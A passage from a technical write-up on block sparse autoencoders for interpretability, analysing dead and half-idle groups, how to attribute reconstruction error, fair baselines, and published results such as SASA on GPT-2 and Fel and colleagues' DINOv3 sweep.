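2. On the first half, find the principal directions of $r + c_g$, and set aside those outside the subspace the group already uses.
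3. On the second half, measure how much of the error $r$ lies along the directions set aside.
4. Measure the same quantity on inputs where the group is silent, matched for the total length of the error.

If the error along these directions is clearly larger when the group is active, the group has lost dimensions that belong to its concept. If the error is about the same whether or not the group is active, the low rank is probably correct, and the directions belong to something that occurs independently of the group. If SASA's penalty caused the loss, the formula above predicts that rare groups lost the most.

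One can use the same comparison to look for filler in groups with high utilisation. If the variance of $r + c_g$ on active inputs is similar to the variance of $r$ on silent inputs along a small axis that the group does use, that would suggest the axis is reconstructing background variation. Running both tests on all three designs on DINOv3 would show how much of the gap between 2.7 and ten dimensions is lost structure and how much is filler.

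## How much reconstruction is lost, and how can the loss be attributed?

Dead, duplicate and half-idle groups can raise reconstruction error. But a block dictionary may reconstruct worse than an ordinary SAE even when no group has these problems, because directions that have to switch on together are less flexible than ones that switch on separately. The extra loss terms that keep groups alive can also raise the error. Papers usually report one number that combines these effects.

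To separate them, let $E$ be the error of a block dictionary that started with $G$ groups and used some remedy, and let $A$ be the number of groups still alive at the end. Let $E^*(n)$ be the error of a block dictionary with $n$ groups that all stay healthy without a remedy. Then

$$E - E_{\text{SAE}} = \underbrace{E^*(G) - E_{\text{SAE}}}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E^*(A) - E^*(G)}_{\text{dead capacity}} + \underbrace{E - E^*(A)}_{\text{remedy}}$$

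The remedy term is the remainder, so it also includes damage from duplicate and dominant groups. The grouping term can be positive or negative, depending on which ordinary SAE is used to measure $E_{\text{SAE}}$.

### What should be held equal?

A fair baseline for a block dictionary with 8,192 groups, $b = 4$ and $k = 16$ could match its number of active units (16 latents), active coordinates (64 latents) or parameters (32,768 latents in total), or its compute. For block dictionaries, matching parameters nearly matches compute too, because the encoder has to score every direction. A routed dictionary such as the Switch SAE can hold far more parameters for the same compute.

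With 16 active latents, the SAE describes each input with 16 numbers, compared with the block dictionary's 64, and will usually reconstruct it less accurately. With 64 active latents out of 32,768, the SAE has the advantage. If its latents can take either sign, it can copy the block dictionary's decoder and produce every code that the block dictionary can, along with many others. With ideal encoders, grouping therefore can't reduce the error in this comparison, so any advantage for groups has to come from easier training.

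The SAE needs more bits to specify which latents are active because it chooses them individually rather than in groups. Specifying 64 of 32,768 latents takes about 664 bits, while specifying 16 of 8,192 groups takes about 164.

Comparing how much variance two dictionaries explain can be misleading when they use different numbers of active coordinates. One developer trained both a block dictionary, *bsf_070926*, and an ordinary SAE, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B. The block dictionary explains 86.5 percent of the variance, according to its model card, and the SAE explains about 80.4 percent. But the block dictionary uses 1,024 active coordinates on each token (16 groups of 64 dimensions), while the SAE uses 80.

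### SASA on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions (24,576), training tokens (300 million) and active coordinates (120, which in SASA is 20 groups of six). SASA recovered 98.7 percent of the language model's loss, against 99.6 percent for a top-k SAE and 99.7 percent for the best baseline. SASA's unrecovered share is therefore three to four times as large, though still only 1.3 percent.

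In return, SASA had less absorption, a failure in which a concept's main latents are weak or inactive on some inputs, where other latents represent the concept instead. Across ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, mean absorption was 23.9 percent for SASA and 46.4 percent for the best baseline. A classifier given at most six coordinates identified the family member, such as the particular weekday, with 86.2 percent accuracy using SASA and 68.9 percent using the best baseline.

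A second set of runs with 12,288 directions varied the group size and the number of active coordinates. It gives the following percentages of loss recovered:

| Active coordinates | Top-k SAE | SASA, $b = 2$ | SASA, $b = 4$ | SASA, $b = 6$ | SASA, $b = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7 | 96.8 | – | 95.8 | – |
| 60 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.3 | – |
| 120 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
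| 240 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Along each row, wider groups generally recover less. But matching on the number of active units instead of active coordinates reverses the ranking. With $b = 6$ and 240 active coordinates, SASA activates 40 groups and recovers 99.3 percent, slightly more than the top-k SAE does with 60 latents.

The comparison between SASA columns is the better evidence on grouping, because the top-k runs differ from SASA in other ways. The SASA runs used normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup, and the baselines used neither. SASA also has a rank penalty and an auxiliary loss weight of 1, compared with the usual 1/32 for AuxK. On synthetic data, adding the rank penalty lowered explained variance from 98.3 to 97.2 percent, so part of SASA's deficit on GPT-2 may come from this penalty. A SASA run with $b = 1$ would show how much of the gap between the first two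 columns comes from these differences.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. On Mistral-7B, SASA recovered 95.1 percent of the loss, while a published SAE with a ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty recovered 94.1 percent. SASA used half as many directions and had 80 active coordinates instead of 285.

Grouping should hurt less when concepts really have several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on sums of four features drawn from 256, with the rank penalty off and 4,096 directions in each dictionary. The percentages of variance explained within each feature's own subspace were:

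| Active coordinates | Dictionary | 1-dim. features | 4-dim. | 8-dim. | 12-dim. | 16-dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Top-k SAE | 99.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| 64 | SASA, $b = 16$ | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| 32 | Top-k SAE | 99.6 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 47.1 |
| 32 | SASA, $b = 8$ | 91.6 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |

With 64 active coordinates, grouping lowered the score only for one-dimensional features. With 32 active coordinates, each group had eight dimensions, and SASA scored lower than the top-k SAE on features that were much smaller than a group or needed one and a half groups. SASA scored higher on 16-dimensional features because the top-k SAE had too few latents for them. The loss from grouping therefore depends on how well the group size $b$ fits the concepts in the data, and a dictionary with one $b$ for all groups can't fit every concept.

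### The DINOv3 sweep and description length

Fel and colleagues trained 288 block dictionaries on the final layer of DINOv3, 96 for each of their three designs. They varied $G$ from 4,096 to 32,768, $k$ from 8 to 64 and $b$ from 1 to 32, leaving out combinations with more than 160,000 directions or 400 active coordinates.

Variance explained rose with $G$, $k$ and $b$ in all three designs. Larger groups helped most in small dictionaries, since a large dictionary can cover a concept with several small groups. These curves don't show which design or group size is best. At fixed $G$ and $k$, moving from $b = 1$ to $b = 4$ quadruples both the parameters and the active coordinates, so variance explained should rise.

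The sweep also contains pairs of dictionaries that could be compared to measure more directly how much reconstruction error grouping adds. For example, the dictionary with 8,192 groups, $b = 4$ and $k = 16$ has the same number of directions and active coordinates as the one with 32,768 latents and $k = 64$. The difference between their errors would give the grouping term for that budget, apart from the effect of any difference in dead units.

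Fel and colleagues instead compare dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. In the notation used here, it is

$$L_\delta = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + \sum_g f_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_{gj}}{\delta}\Big) + \sum_a \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\rho_a}{\delta}\Big) + \frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N$$

- The binomial term pays for naming the $k$ active groups.
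- The sum over groups pays for their codes, where $f_g$ is the firing rate and $\lambda_{gj}$ are the variances of the group's code when it is active.
- The sum over $a$ pays for correcting the reconstruction error, whose variances along its principal axes are $\rho_a$.
- The last term spreads the cost of the dictionary itself over $N$ inputs.

The distortion $\delta$ is the error the receiver will tolerate. To choose it, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and fed them to classifiers trained on the originals. Image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until variance explained fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. A drop from 0.91 to 0.89 may therefore matter for depth estimation, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.93 may make no difference to classification.

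At a distortion of 20 percent, the Grassmannian design, whose directions are perpendicular within each group, had the shortest descriptions with groups of 2 to 4 dimensions. Larger groups leave less error to correct, but each active group has more coordinates to transmit. The best size was smaller in wider dictionaries. The design with a free encoder did best with groups of 1 to 3 dimensions, while the Group Lasso version tolerated larger groups but left more error. The minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of $b$.

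Description length is a poor detector of dead groups. The binomial term includes them as possible choices, but if 40 percent of 32,768 groups are dead and $k = 16$, this adds only about 12 bits to a term that would otherwise be 184 bits. Dead groups also add to the dictionary term, but that contribution shrinks as $N$ grows. However, computing $L_\delta$ requires the firing rate of every group, so Fel and colleagues could count the dead groups in all 288 dictionaries without further training.

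### Good reconstruction without recovery

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well without giving each concept its own unit. Measuring how well a dictionary recovers concepts requires knowing the true ones, so Fel and colleagues built synthetic activations from 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors were one-dimensional, and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four factors, with no noise.

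Each factor's score was the share of its variance reconstructed by a single group alone, the one whose firing best predicted the factor's presence. An ordinary SAE could use as many latents as the factor has dimensions, so it could use two for a circle. An SAE that covers a circle with eight latents for different arcs may reconstruct the sum accurately and still score badly, because no two of those latents cover the whole circle.

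| Dictionary | Variance recovered per factor | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Three block designs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| Ordinary top-k SAE | about 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE passes its input through a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values, before computing each group's code. This distorts shapes that extend in both directions from the origin. SMixAE also selects groups across a whole batch, so some inputs get more groups than others. The repair removes the rectifier and selects the top $k$ groups separately for each input. Selecting per input suits this test especially well because every input contains exactly four factors.

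The mixture's total variance explained stalled near 0.47 because it averages components instead of adding them. The repair keeps the local directions the mixture has learned but discards the averaging. For each input, it picks the $k$ subspaces that fit best and solves one least-squares problem over all their directions. A short round of block training can follow. Solving a new problem for every input takes more computation than a block dictionary's single pass. The repair also abandons the assumption the mixture was trained on, so Fel and colleagues present it as a heuristic.

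The repaired mixture reuses what the original had learned, so most of the original's low score came from the decoding and not from dead components. The test is weak evidence about dead capacity in general, because the best free-encoder dictionary had 256 groups for 128 factors, and half of its groups could have died without lowering the score.

### What would 40 percent dead groups cost?

If 40 percent of 32,768 groups are dead, 19,661 are left. The natural comparison is a healthy dictionary that started with about 19,700 groups and the same $b$ and $k$. If both have the same error, the dead groups only wasted width, which amounts to about 80 million unused parameters with $b = 4$ and $d = 768$. If the damaged run has higher error, something is also wrong with the surviving groups. It could also have lower error, because its survivors came from a larger pool of random starting points.

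If error falls as $n^{-a}$ with the number of live groups $n$, losing 40 percent of the groups multiplies the error by $0.6^{-a}$ through lost width alone. SASA gives a rough value of $a$ for groups. With $b = 6$ and 120 active coordinates, doubling the number of groups from 2,048 to 4,096 reduced the unrecovered loss from 1.5 to 1.3 percent, which gives $a \approx 0.21$. The error would rise by about 11 percent, or by 5 to 17 percent given the rounding of those figures. This estimate extrapolates to a dictionary eight times as wide and assumes that few of SASA's own groups were dead.

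The loss from dead single latents is of a similar order of magnitude. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' experiments on attention outputs, the SAE with about half of its latents dead had 5 percent higher error than the one with almost none dead.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) offer a reason why so many missing units might raise error so little. In their model, a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, and the concept of rank $i$ occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If each concept needs one latent, error falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. They speculate that $\alpha$ could match the scaling exponents of language models, 0.07 to 0.34, in which case 40 percent dead units would raise error by 4 to 19 percent. They also suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how fast firing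 rates fall with rank in real SAEs. But the measured slopes of 0.57 to 0.74 correspond to $1+\alpha$, not $\alpha$, so the slopes don't support that higher estimate.

In this model, a dictionary with 40 percent fewer units misses 40 percent of the concepts it could have learned. The missing concepts are rare, so leaving them out barely raises the average error. Someone looking for a rare concept in the dictionary would notice the loss much more.

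Ordinary SAEs can lose concepts even when all their latents are alive. If splitting a common curved concept into ever finer pieces keeps reducing the error, latents accumulate on that concept. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. A block dictionary avoids this if one group holds the whole shape, but then each dead group is more likely to result in a lost concept. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. When the strength of a synthetic concept also varied, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. This is their strongest argument that real SAEs don't have the problem, but it applies only if real concepts vary in the same way.

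Dead units can also distort the measurement of width. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), widening the sparsest dictionaries trained on the model's activations had no measurable effect on error, possibly because training never revived their dead latents. Plotting error against nominal width would make extra capacity look useless in that case, so the horizontal axis should show the number of live groups. All points on the curve also have to come from the same layer, because the share of dead latents can vary by layer. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found more than 80 percent of latents dead in early layers of ESM3 and under 20 percent in later ones.

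### Measuring the price of the remedy

A remedy can reduce the error by keeping groups alive and raise it by pulling them away from what they reconstruct best. Switching it on and off measures only the net effect. To separate the two, one needs several runs on the same activations, with the same seeds and the same order of batches:

1. Train without the remedy at several values of $G$, and plot error against the number of live groups.
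2. Train with the remedy at one of those values, and compare its error with the curve at the same number of live groups.
3. Repeat the run with the remedy, but switch it off for the last tenth of training. If the error falls and the groups stay alive, the remedy was holding the error up.
4. Repeat the runs with and without the remedy on a layer where hardly any groups die. Any increase in error there is close to the pure price, because the remedy has almost nothing to repair.

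The runs without the remedy should also get extra training steps to match its compute. AuxK added about 10 percent to compute in Gao and colleagues' setup, but the overhead can be much larger. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), the auxiliary loss took as much compute as adding a second level of latents to the dictionary.

Each run should report error, dead share, load spread and redundancy together, because error and dead share are not enough on their own. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose latent scores depend less on the length of the activation. With AuxK on, both kinds had almost no dead latents and explained about 77 percent of the variance. Yet the best single latent identified a concept with 66.7 percent accuracy in the ordinary SAE and 81.3 percent in the other. The average error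 also hid that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Each run should therefore also report error by activation length.

Redundancy should be counted among live groups only. Michaud and colleagues found that some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose directions nearly matched a neighbour's. In the SAE they examined more closely, each of those neighbours was dead. Such a pair looks like duplication but contains only one working latent.

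Published studies cover parts of this experiment, mostly on single latents:

- **Dead share with the remedy on and off.** *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings, using three seeds. AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 active, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active. The 95 percent interval around 38 was plus or minus 116, so even a large effect can vary considerably between seeds.
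- **Error and dead share, but with other settings changed.** Without AuxK, Naihin and Stambler's ordinary SAEs had 61 to 83 percent dead latents at three layers of Qwen3-8B. Those runs used 16,384 latents and 50 million tokens, while the main runs with AuxK used 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The difference in error between them can't be attributed to AuxK.
- **Two remedies at nearly the same dead share.** In the experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the error was 1.6 percent higher with AuxK than with their initialisation, although both left almost no dead latents. The gap may be the price of AuxK, or the initialisation may help in some other way.

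For groups, the closest thing to an ablation is a pair of model cards. The block dictionary *bsf_070926* had no load balancing, and only 362 of its 4,096 groups were alive. About eight were always on and carried around half of the energy. These eight groups have 64 dimensions each and can together span up to 512, so a large part of the reconstruction may come from what is effectively a fixed linear map.

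A second dictionary by the same developer, *bsf_071226*, adds a bias to each group's code length before selecting the top 16. Training raises the bias of groups that fire on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, lowers it for groups that fire on more than half, and lets it decay for the rest. This minimum-load rule with an added ceiling kept 1,927 of 2,048 groups alive. The dictionary explained 84.8 percent of the variance, compared with 86.5 percent for the unbalanced dictionary.

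The 1.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of balancing, because the unbalanced dictionary started with twice as many groups, its figure comes from held-out data while the other comes from the end of training, and each is a single run. But the share of dead groups fell from 91 to 6 percent without a large change in error, which suggests that variance explained is insensitive to most of these groups. This is consistent with how rarely many of them fire. About 1,700 of the balanced dictionary's groups each fire on roughly 1 token in 10,000, so together they fill about 0.17 of the 16 places on an average token, or 1 percent. Their usefulness has to be measured on the tokens where they fire.

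Part of the loss in reconstruction quality could be measured without retraining. The released dictionary stores its biases and applies them whenever it encodes a token. Setting them to zero and encoding the same tokens again would show how much error comes from selecting groups by something other than code length. Measuring how the biases changed what the groups learned would require a second training run with the same width and data.
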